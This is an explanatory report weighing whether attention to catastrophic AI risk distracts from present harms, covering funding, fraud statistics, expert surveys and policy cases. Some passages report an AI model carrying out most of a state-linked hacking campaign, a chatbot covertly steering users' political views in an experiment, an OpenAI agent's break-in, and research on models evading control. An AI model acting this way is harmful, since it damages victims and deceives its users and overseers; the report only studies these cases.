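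In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claimed only that talking about distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones. The result changed the debate, or at least confirmed a change. Arvind Narayanan, whose newsletter had complained in 2023 that science-fiction worries were drawing attention away from present harms, said publicly that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He saw no sign of it among advocacy groups either, since those concerned with safety and those concerned with ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts despite their reluctance to cooperate.

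Others think the institutional question is still open. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts that the experiments weigh against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis for individuals, but it doesn't treat them as settling how institutions set agendas, award funds or choose experts. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

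### Worry may stretch further than attention

The covid-19 pandemic let researchers study a sudden new worry outside a survey experiment. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023) compared attention to threats such as climate change, terrorism and unemployment with worry about them in six metropolitan areas in the United States, Italy and China. As the pandemic spread, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. People who worried more about covid-19 were also more likely to support climate policies, even after the researchers controlled for political ideology.

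The study concluded that attention to threats may be finite but found little evidence that worry is. This distinction matters for AI because Hoes and Gilardi measured something much closer to worry than to attention. A newspaper could print fewer stories about scams during a month of extinction warnings while its readers went on fearing scams as much as before. If officials respond to news coverage rather than survey answers, the drop in scam stories could still have consequences.

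But the pandemic closed schools and offices and filled the news for months. Warnings about AI have never come close to that, and existential risk appeared in only about 7 percent of articles reporting AI's negative effects up to October 2024. A pandemic probably affects attention to climate change far more than an open letter could affect attention to fraud.

### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

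*Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023), published on the Effective Altruism Forum, was the most systematic early attempt to examine the question using more than opinions. It looked at policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and the history of environmentalism. Grunewald disclosed working in AI governance and feeling closer to people who worry about extinction than to their critics.

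The search analysis covered 14 topics from January 2022 onwards. Grunewald's model controlled for general interest in AI, which might raise interest in both extinction and, say, algorithmic bias. It estimated how much searches for each topic changed when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies.

For ten of the 14 topics, the result was indistinguishable from zero. Searches for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Grunewald treats copyright as the one possible exception to the finding that attention to present harms did not fall, but searches for "AI ethics" also fell slightly, by 0.1, and the range for that estimate excluded zero. The four clear results are therefore evenly split on whether concern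 about catastrophe distracts from present harms.

All of this assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search. Grunewald says that this assumption is false and the evidence is weak. For example, a week of television programmes on every danger of AI would raise searches for both extinction and bias, which could hide a real distraction effect. The search topics are also a poor guide to misuse because they did not include fraud or hacking. The closest was lethal autonomous weapons, for which the model showed no clear effect.

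Prominent critics of AI companies gained Twitter followers at least as quickly during the extinction warnings of spring 2023 as before. Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker each had a sudden jump in followers. This may only mean that a public dispute draws attention to both sides.

The grants are stronger evidence. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced plans to spend more than $200 million on present harms, with no stated deadline. Grunewald notes that foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so these figures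 rule out an immediate collapse in funding but not a slower decline.

Grunewald found one sign of distraction in policy. Three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with bias and misinformation. Grunewald found this reasonable because a global summit suits a global danger. The American bills of that year are evidence against distraction, since they included proposals on deepfakes, electoral interference, privacy and workers' rights.

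Grunewald came to doubt that the question was worth so much argument, because people who agreed on how large each risk was would have little reason to argue about whether one distracts from the other.

### Where the money has gone since 2025

After the 2023 summit, the British government set up the AI Safety Institute to test the most advanced models. It is the best available example of an institution founded largely out of concern about catastrophe. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute gained a team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

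UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that the institute was hiring someone that July to lead its work on criminal misuse. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes cybercrime and impersonation scams as existing problems. The institute also runs a £5 million fund that gives researchers up to £200,000 per project for work on subjects including misuse, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

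An institute built around catastrophe thus added misuse to its work and dropped whatever focus it had on bias, a structural harm. The extent of that earlier focus is disputed. UKTN describes the change as removing a focus on bias, which drew criticism from the fact-checking organisation Full Fact. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start, in which case there was little to remove. In its announcement, the government did not attribute the change to concern about extinction. It presented the new focus as a way to build public confidence in AI and speed up economic growth, and it might have dropped bias for those reasons even without that concern.

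The pattern continued in the British budget package of 24 October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists these sums:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Detecting biological threats and developing countermeasures | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute, additional funding | £120 million |
| Finding weaknesses in critical computer systems | £70 million |
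| Using AI agents for cyber defence | £60 million |
| Studying how AI will change jobs | £10 million a year |

The four security items total £415 million. The work on jobs would take more than 40 years to cost as much. A large part of the security money would protect people against hackers and terrorists, though not all of it is for stopping bad actors, because biological surveillance also helps against natural outbreaks and the institute tests for several kinds of danger.

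Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that concern about AI safety had grown after security incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their own models. Alarm about AI systems seems to have been followed by more money for defences against human attackers. This order of events doesn't prove that the alarm led to the funding, but it is the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts for misuse.

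The American figures are much smaller. Congress gave the federal center that tests AI models up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June 2026 a House committee unanimously backed a bill that would authorize $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the center would need. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that by November the center's name included "Super Intelligence". By then it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

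Most American money for stopping criminals and hostile states is outside the testing center's budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $11.5 billion for the FBI, whose work includes combating financial fraud, child predators and foreign threats. Giving the center's entire $10 million to the FBI would increase the bureau's budget by less than 0.1 percent, so even if the center spent all its money on catastrophic risks, it would not be depriving the police of significant funding.

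The House committee's session also shows how a structural harm can be neglected for reasons unrelated to concern about catastrophe. The committee approved bills on tracing the origin of digital content and on recording flaws in AI systems, both of which could help against misuse. It also approved a bill on measuring the energy and water that data centres use. Luz Rivas, a Democrat, wanted to extend that bill to cover the effects on nearby communities, but said the majority had threatened to withdraw it if she offered the amendment. The chairman replied that members should not assume an amendment would automatically be considered. As Roll Call describes it, the dispute had nothing to do with extinction.

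### When worries reinforce each other

Some people think the distraction hypothesis gets the relationship backwards. Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* borrows from economics the terms "complements", for concerns where more of one leads to more of the other, and "substitutes", for concerns where more of one leads to less of the other. Concerns about police brutality and about police faking evidence are probably complements, because each makes people more willing to believe that the police misbehave. Concern about obstruction in Congress has little effect either way on concern about new covid variants. The post struggles to find any pair of worries that people treat as substitutes, apart from present and future dangers of AI.

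An experiment on AI in health care offers some support for the view that the two concerns reinforce each other. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) sorted the harms that people named into 17 types. People who had read no story mostly named damage to health, loss of services and invasion of privacy. Those who read speculative stories gave more varied answers, and those who also discussed the stories gave the most varied answers, including violence aided by technology. By the study's measure, the three groups' answers were as varied as if they had been spread evenly over about five, eight and 13 types, respectively. However, the stories were not about human extinction, and people who name more harms may not do more about them.

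The Astral Codex Ten post finds a plausible conflict over money. For example, a charity with a fixed sum for disability has to choose between researching cures and supporting disabled people now. The post argues that AI was different because money for long-term risk came from donors such as Elon Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund. If the fund stopped supporting AI research, it would probably turn to preventing nuclear war or pandemics rather than fighting algorithmic bias.

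That answer is less complete now that governments pay for the work. The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. A researcher who spends a month studying how models evade control can't spend it studying scams, so the two subjects compete within that budget. Over several years, alarm about one can still help both if it leads the Treasury to enlarge the budget for both, as may have happened in October 2026.

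The two concerns also compete less when they share a remedy. For example, securing a hospital's computers protects it from both criminals and a runaway agent. In a contrasting example from Swoboda and colleagues, a developer worried about bias might remove toxic and prejudiced material from a model's training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this does nothing to prevent it. These priorities conflict when engineering time is limited.

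A third condition is whether both dangers come from the same opponent. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people worried about ethics and people worried about safety should unite because both need to restrain the AI companies. This argument works well for structural harm and loss of control, but less well for crime, where the companies can be allies of the police. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, are giving Britain's biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

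A subtler kind of competition is over remedies. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* compares "safe AI" with efforts to reform criminal justice, where activists who could not challenge punishment itself ended up asking only for fair procedures. Campaigners against AI companies' use of people's data and labour may likewise find that officials will discuss audits and tests but not whether companies should use that data and labour at all. The harm these critics care most about could then drop out of the discussion, even if present harm as a whole received as many hours as before. This is less likely to happen with misuse, since hardly anyone argues that fraud should be allowed.

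The evidence gives little reason to think that concern about catastrophe has taken resources from efforts to prevent misuse. The case is stronger for efforts to address structural harm, but the competing priorities there have often been economic growth and national security. The worry expressed in Noema, that concern about extinction would distract regulators, remains untested.

### How to test institutions

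A convincing test would need to change how much attention officials give to catastrophe without changing anything else. Researchers could recruit, say, 200 committees in state legislatures and city councils. Half, chosen at random, would receive expert briefings on catastrophic risk from AI, and the rest would receive equally long briefings on road safety. Researchers should assign whole committees instead of individual members, because members of the same committee may tell each other what they learned. For the next two years, long enough to include a full budget, researchers would record hours of hearings, staff assignments, bills and spending.

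Testing whether concern about catastrophe distracts from present harm requires a comparison group. Suppose that time spent on AI misuse rises from 10 hours to 14 in committees briefed on road safety, but only from 10 hours to 12 in committees briefed on catastrophe. The catastrophe briefings reduced the time spent on misuse by two hours, but anyone who looked only at the committees that received them would see an increase and conclude that there was no distraction. Lists of new laws and growing grants, the main evidence so far, can't reveal a loss of this kind.

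The researchers could then calculate a displacement rate:

Displacement = hours lost to misuse ÷ hours gained by catastrophe

If catastrophe gained five hours in this example, the rate is 2 ÷ 5, or 40 percent, and the other three hours came from subjects such as farming or housing. A rate of 100 percent would mean that the two AI concerns compete only with each other. A rate of zero would mean that they don't compete, and a negative rate would mean that attention to catastrophe increases attention to misuse. Structural harm would need its own calculation, since the British case suggests that it could lose time while misuse gains it. The researchers would have to decide in advance how to count a hearing on terrorists and bioweapons, which is about both misuse and catastrophe.

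A briefing is much milder than the events of September 2026, so researchers should study those events too. They could compare agencies that settled their budgets just before the warnings began on 8 September with similar agencies that settled theirs just after. But on 10 September OpenAI told the Australian government about its agent's break-in, so an official who moved money that month might have been responding either to a prediction about the end of humanity or to the break-in.

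## What criminals and states do with AI, and how large the harm is

If officials neglect AI misuse, the consequences depend on how much harm criminals and states do with AI, and nobody has a reliable total. In 2025, Americans reported nearly a billion dollars of losses that they linked to AI. Other records count abusive videos or hacked organisations. Only a few experiments have measured uplift, the difference that AI makes.

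### Fraud and impersonation

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), its annual report on Americans' internet crime complaints, is the first in 25 years with a section on AI, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). People filed 22,364 complaints with some link to AI and reported losing $893 million. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* counts just over a million complaints in total, so AI figured in about 2 percent of complaints and 4 percent of reported losses.

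Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-linked losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

| Type of crime | Reported losses in 2025 | Losses linked to AI | Share linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| All other internet crime | $12.3 billion | $261 million | 2.1% |
| **Total** | **$20.9 billion** | **$893 million** | **4.3%** |

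The AI-linked total is close to the $929 million that Americans lost to romance scams and well below the $3 billion they lost to business email compromise, according to the FBI's ranking of crimes. The comparison is only rough, because a romance scam that used a cloned voice could count in both totals.

The average AI-linked complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. AI may not be the reason. Investment scams tend to take large sums from each victim, and they make up 71 percent of AI-linked losses but only 41 percent of all losses.

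AI doesn't seem to have shifted fraud towards older victims, though voice cloning has a reputation as a crime against the old. AARP, which represents older Americans, reports that people aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, or 37 percent of the total. Their share of AI-linked losses was similar, at $352 million or 39 percent.

SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right as a measure of how much fraud involves AI, since many victims can't tell whether software wrote a message or produced a voice. But the losses AI caused could be less than $893 million, because many of the victims would have lost the money to a human caller anyway. If AI raised fraudsters' success rate from 20 to 30 percent, as in the earlier example of added risk, it would account for a third of the losses, or about $300 million. Some complaints may also mention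 AI only because the scammer promised profits from a nonexistent AI trading program.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) measured uplift more directly in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They sent deceptive emails to 101 participants and counted who clicked the link. Generic spam had a click rate of 12 percent, compared with 54 percent both for emails by human experts and for emails that AI produced without human help. AI did not improve on the experts' click rate, but it would let an unskilled fraudster match it with far less work. Several more steps would have to succeed before someone who clicked lost money.

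More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, produced the International AI Safety Report 2026. It describes the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but finds little systematic data on how common or serious these crimes are.

### Intrusion and espionage

Much of what outsiders know about AI-assisted hacking comes from the companies whose products the hackers used. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services. The criminal sometimes demanded ransoms of more than $500,000, though the victims may not have paid them.

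In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state group. The group used Anthropic's model Claude to target about 30 companies and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people stepped in for a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that did not work.

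A well-funded intelligence service could probably have broken into a few of those 30 targets with its own staff, so the campaign is better evidence that attackers use AI than that AI makes any one attack more likely to succeed. AI clearly saved labour. If people do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations, provided nothing else limits them. Harm would then rise even if each attack were no more likely to succeed.

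Other companies saw less change. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including hackers, scammers and propagandists. It found that they were adding AI to "old playbooks to move faster" but not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Google reached a similar conclusion in January 2025 after reviewing how government-backed hackers used its Gemini model. By November, however, it had reported malicious software that queried a language model while running, including software that Russian state hackers had used against Ukraine.

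These reports all predate Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, so they are a poor guide to what an attacker could do with a newer model. The International AI Safety Report confirms that criminals and state-linked hackers use AI in their operations, but leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it.

HSToday reports that fraud accounted for more than $17.7 billion of Americans' losses to internet crime, which leaves about $3 billion for everything else, including hacking. These complaint data are little help in measuring the harm from spying, because a stolen state secret has no market price and the victim may never learn of the theft.

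### Sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of this kind in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It placed 65 percent of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under British law.

AI's contribution is easier to see here than in fraud. Criminals defrauded pensioners long before chatbots existed, but convincing fabricated video was rare until AI tools could produce it, so AI accounts for nearly all of these videos. The foundation's analysts may also have looked harder for them in 2025, but extra searching could hardly explain a more than 250-fold increase.

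Most abuse imagery still doesn't depend on AI. The foundation confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery in 2025, 7 percent more than the year before. Dividing the AI count by this total would not give AI's share, because the total counts reports, and one report can cover many images.

The foundation has found AI imagery of real children, including past victims of abuse. New images can harm these victims again years after the abuse ended. Images that show no real child still take up the time of police trying to find children in danger, and totals of financial losses don't include either harm.

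### Influence campaigns

In July 2025, Microsoft identified more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content online, more than double the number in July 2024 and more than ten times the number in 2023. These figures measure how much propagandists produced, regardless of whether anyone saw it or was persuaded by it. The International AI Safety Report found that, in experiments, AI-generated material can change beliefs as effectively as human writing, but that its use for manipulation in the real world was not yet widespread.

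A chatbot could also quietly steer the people who rely on it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Users' opinions moved by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinions by 21 points.

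The chatbot could clearly persuade people, so the covert version probably had a weak effect because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, or because the chatbot has to argue gently to avoid notice. This is reassuring about one kind of manipulation, but less so about a government that controls a chatbot with 100 million users, since a shift of 1 point would be equivalent to a million people changing their minds. The experiment also measured opinions on a single policy, and people change their views on a policy more easily than their loyalty to a party.

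### Weapons

On 1 January 2025 a soldier blew up a truck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He died, and seven people had minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful activities. If OpenAI was right, he could have found the same information with a search engine.

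Researchers have studied uplift most carefully in biology, where the potential harm is greatest. Language models score higher than experts on many written tests of laboratory knowledge, but earlier hands-on studies were rare and had ten participants or fewer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices working in a laboratory to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025.

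The AI models made no significant difference. In the group that had them, 5.2 percent of people (about four) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (about five) in the group without them. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In a later analysis, the researchers estimated that it did about 1.4 times as well as the other group on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would be a disadvantage, to 2.62.

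The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because both groups had so few successes that it could have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The participants were novices, so the result is weak evidence about how much the models would help a trained biologist who lacks one piece of knowledge.

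Newer models have led to more cautious judgments. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which concerns help with known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews the safety documents of new models, agreed with that judgment but doubted that the tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

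These judgments are consistent with the trial. Companies take precautions when they can no longer rule out the danger, because waiting for proof that novices could succeed would mean releasing the dangerous model first. The International AI Safety Report notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices.

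### Why nobody can give a total

Even for crimes that Americans report, estimates of the losses involving AI vary widely. The 2025 total is $893 million if AI played a part only where complaints mention it, and $20.9 billion if it played some part in every internet crime. The true figure is somewhere between, and victims usually can't find out whether AI was used.

Many more victims never complain to the FBI, which makes the total too small. Some kinds of victims are also less likely to report than others, which distorts the mix of crimes it reflects. A company that loses $2 million has lawyers and insurers who want a police record, whereas a teenager whose classmate makes a fake nude image of her may tell nobody.

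The companies' threat reports have a different weakness because they cover only the misuse that each company detects on its own products and chooses to publish. Companies have reason to publicise the attacks they catch. No company can monitor a criminal who runs a downloaded model on a private computer, so the attackers who take most care to hide are the least likely to appear in any report. A rise in published cases may mean more misuse, better detection or more interest from the press.

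Governments' use of AI against their own citizens hardly appears in any of these records. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which one anonymous expert said that some governments already choose to discriminate with AI on a large scale, and gave the treatment of the Uyghurs in China as an example. The survey classed this under discrimination instead of misuse, although the expert described it as intentional. Uyghurs cannot file a complaint with the authorities responsible, and a state that builds its own systems has no American supplier to report it.

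### What 272 experts expect

When records are this incomplete, researchers can instead ask people who study the dangers. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

The experts considered 24 risks from AI over the following five years. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely they thought each level was. They did this once assuming that nobody takes additional precautions and once assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective ones. All the experts also picked up to three of the 24 risks as their top concerns.

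| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Same, with practical precautions | Experts who chose it as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Misalignment | 3.44 or less | about 17% | 9% | 21.6% or less |
| Fraud and scams | 3.44 or less | above 5% | 5 to 10% | 21.6% or less |

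Misalignment here means AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, so it is the closest of the 24 risks to loss of control. Neither misalignment nor fraud was among the five most severe risks or the five most common top concerns, and the upper limits in the table are based on this. The range for fraud with precautions is based on all 24 risks staying above 5 percent and fraud not being among the five that stayed above 10 percent.

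Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common top concern, appearing on 26.8 percent of experts' lists. That is about double the 12.5 percent each risk would have received if experts had spread their choices evenly. But nearly three-quarters of the experts left weapons and cyberattacks off their lists, so they were far from agreement. Large-scale disinformation and surveillance, another kind of misuse, came third with 22.1 percent.

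The severity scores are too close to rank the risks. Three risks tied at 3.49, including a reckless race between AI developers or states, and the fifth-highest score was 3.44. The 21.0 percent estimate for weapons and cyberattacks has a margin of error from 15.1 to 27.5 percent, and the estimate for misalignment falls within that range.

The categories also fit the debate over bad actors only loosely. The one for weapons and cyberattacks includes both autonomous weapons that armies build openly and a lone attacker with a commercial chatbot. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines fraud to include gaining any personal advantage by cheating or manipulation, and counts humiliating sexual imagery. In the full study, the category also includes plagiarism in schools, so a single score covers both plagiarized essays and stolen pensions.

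The experts who responded may be more worried than experts in general. The researchers invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part; others volunteered. Respondents rated severity only in fields they knew, and someone who has chosen to study cyberattacks probably finds them alarming. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also acknowledge that their experts have no record of accurate forecasts, and that specialists tend to give extreme events much higher probabilities than successful forecasters do.

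In a comment on the announcement by Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of each risk and not only AI. If they would hardly change, AI may have just become part of everything, including crimes and wars that would have happened anyway. The experts were not asked to estimate the same harms in a world without AI, so the survey can't show how much risk AI adds. Its 21 percent is an estimate of catastrophe involving AI, and the added risk could be much smaller.

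### A low bar for catastrophe

The survey's 21 percent chance of catastrophe within five years includes outcomes much milder than the end of civilisation. An outcome was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. MIT FutureTech told experts who foresaw several kinds of harm to use the highest level that any one harm reached, so a purely financial disaster in which nobody died would qualify.

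Fraud losses could in principle add up to that level over several years. At the 2025 rate, Americans would report about $104 billion of losses to all internet crime over five years, but only $4.5 billion of that would be linked to AI, which falls in the survey's "severe" category, one step lower. For AI-linked losses in the United States alone to total $100 billion between 2026 and 2030, they would have to multiply by 2.3 every year. That would be extraordinary growth, though the survey question covered the whole world, and most American losses to AI-assisted fraud may go uncounted.

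The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a trial run because some risks already did more than $10 billion of damage each year. They admit that the different kinds of harm at each level may not be equivalent. If a life is valued at $1 million, a million deaths are a loss of $1 trillion, ten times the financial threshold for the same level. Human extinction would kill 8,000 times that many people and still receive the same score of 5.

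Saeri and colleagues cite estimates from forecasting tournaments of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, at least 60 times lower than their own experts' figure for weapons and cyberattacks. But the tournament they compare their results with counted only events that killed around 800 million people. It is impossible to say how much of the gap comes from this stricter definition and how much from the forecasters' greater scepticism.

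When definitions differ this much, a lower probability can still mean a greater danger. A 21 percent chance of a million deaths gives an expected toll of 210,000. A 0.01 percent chance of 800 million deaths gives 80,000, and a 0.35 percent chance gives 2.8 million. The forecasters' range therefore runs from below the experts' minimum expected toll to well above it.

Adding the 24 probabilities also would not give an overall chance of disaster. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains that the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, the deaths could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and perhaps also under the AI race if competition had led a company to release the model too early.

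### Whether misuse and catastrophe are rivals

The experts worried most about attacks that use weapons or target computer systems, because some of them could kill a million people. These attacks count as both misuse and catastrophe in the public argument, so any ranking of the two depends largely on where the attacks are placed. Misuse ranks above misalignment if it includes them, but without them it is mostly fraud, abuse and propaganda, which worried the experts less.

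A more sensible comparison is between everyday misuse and the loss of everyone's life. Using the FBI's figure of $893 million a year for misuse, and again valuing each life at $1 million, a one-in-nine-million yearly chance of extinction would equal the harm from misuse. If the true worldwide loss is 100 times larger, the break-even chance is about one in 90,000. Most of the experts and forecasters who have published estimates put the chance of extinction above both figures. Everyday misuse is therefore unlikely to be the larger expected harm unless one distrusts those estimates altogether, which is reasonable given how little evidence they rest on.

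The comparison also leaves out harms that are not measured in money. Nobody has a defensible way to express the harm from 3,440 abusive videos as a fraction of the harm from extinction.

Priorities also depend on how much harm a remedy would avert for its cost, which Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts about. Governments can still compare particular measures by their cost and the harms they would reduce. Such measures include a delay on large payments to new accounts, checks on orders of dangerous biological material, and tests of whether a model obeys an instruction to stop. The checks on biological orders would reduce both misuse and catastrophe, so their value doesn't depend on which ranks higher.

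## How policy debate changes when attackers are named

If debate started from the people who would do harm, lawmakers might ask for more specific evidence, look for remedies outside the AI model, give the work to existing agencies and win support from more parties. Since 2023, governments and one AI company have named attackers in very different ways. All four changes occurred in only one case, an American law against publishing intimate images without consent. Naming the attacker may not have caused them.

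### The Bletchley Park summit

In November 2023 Britain hosted governments at Bletchley Park to discuss the safety of the most advanced AI models. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* groups the discussions under misuse, unexpected capabilities, "rogue AI" and AI's effects on society. The agenda therefore covered attackers, but mainly individuals and groups outside government.

This caused little trouble on biological weapons. Every country at the summit had joined the treaty that bans them, and CSIS expected agreement on safety measures to be reasonably easy. Elsewhere, researchers at the RAND Corporation were already comparing the help a language model could give with what a person could find through an ordinary web search. President Biden's executive order, announced days before the summit, required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and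 it set that amount lower for models trained mainly on biological data.

Delegates at the summit seemed to discuss hacking only by non-state actors. But in Washington, many of the people working on AI and cybersecurity worried most about China, which they feared would steal AI companies' secrets and use AI for industrial espionage. China was at the summit, after the hosts made a major effort to look past the rivalry between states, and CSIS thought a quarrel between rivals would have been out of place. Leaving states out was probably necessary to have China there, but as a result the delegates said little about state hackers, who have the most money and staff.

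The delegates mostly favoured remedies aimed at the models, such as testing them and letting governments see more of what companies were doing. They were wary of open models because a company can't withdraw one after someone discovers a dangerous ability in it. They thought existing systems were "relatively easily controlled".

Most of the civil society groups in London that week had not been invited to the summit, so they met at the British Library. Many feared that governments were abandoning problems such as discrimination. Vice President Kamala Harris took up their complaint in a speech at the American embassy. If a faulty algorithm removes an old man from his health plan, she asked, is that "not existential for him"? Her example has a victim and a company that should answer for the harm, but no attacker.

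### From safety to security

When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, its announcement described attackers mainly by their crimes and named no foreign state. It listed fraud, child sexual abuse, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at a security conference in Munich and spoke of people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life".

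It also gave no figures on how often criminals used AI. Research by the institute and its partners was to provide the evidence later. The partners included the Home Office, the defence ministry's science laboratory and the national cyber security centre, all of which had dealt with criminals or hostile states long before chatbots existed. Separately, the government had already said that month that it would make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for making images of child sexual abuse.

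It is hard to say how much the new name changed the institute's work. Kyle said that the work "won't change", and the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* confirms that staff had been tracking AI's hacking ability since 2023. But the team on criminal misuse was new, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias. The announcement didn't mention loss of control, though staff could still study it under the new name.

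### A law against one act

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the law applies to anyone who knowingly publishes an intimate image of an identifiable person online, whether the image is real or a fake made with AI. The offender could be a former husband, a classmate or a stranger.

If the image is a fake of an adult, prosecutors must prove several things beyond reasonable doubt:

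- the defendant knowingly published it
- the defendant meant to cause harm, or did cause it
- the person shown did not consent to its publication
- that person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting
- it is not a matter of public concern

None of this requires a court to decide what AI can do or will soon be able to do. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child.

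The law requires much less evidence to make a website remove an image. The victim sends a signed notice that gives the image's location and states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The site then has 48 hours to take it down and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. A trial would be far too slow, but the low standard is also the law's weak point. Deleting is the safe choice for a site, which is protected from claims if it removes a lawful picture in good faith but risks a penalty of up to $53,088 if it leaves up an unlawful one. The 19th (2025) reported that digital rights groups feared people would use the law to remove lawful speech, and Privacy Daily's *House Passes Take It Down Act on Near-Unanimous Vote Despite Privacy Concerns* (2025) mentions objections from encryption advocates.

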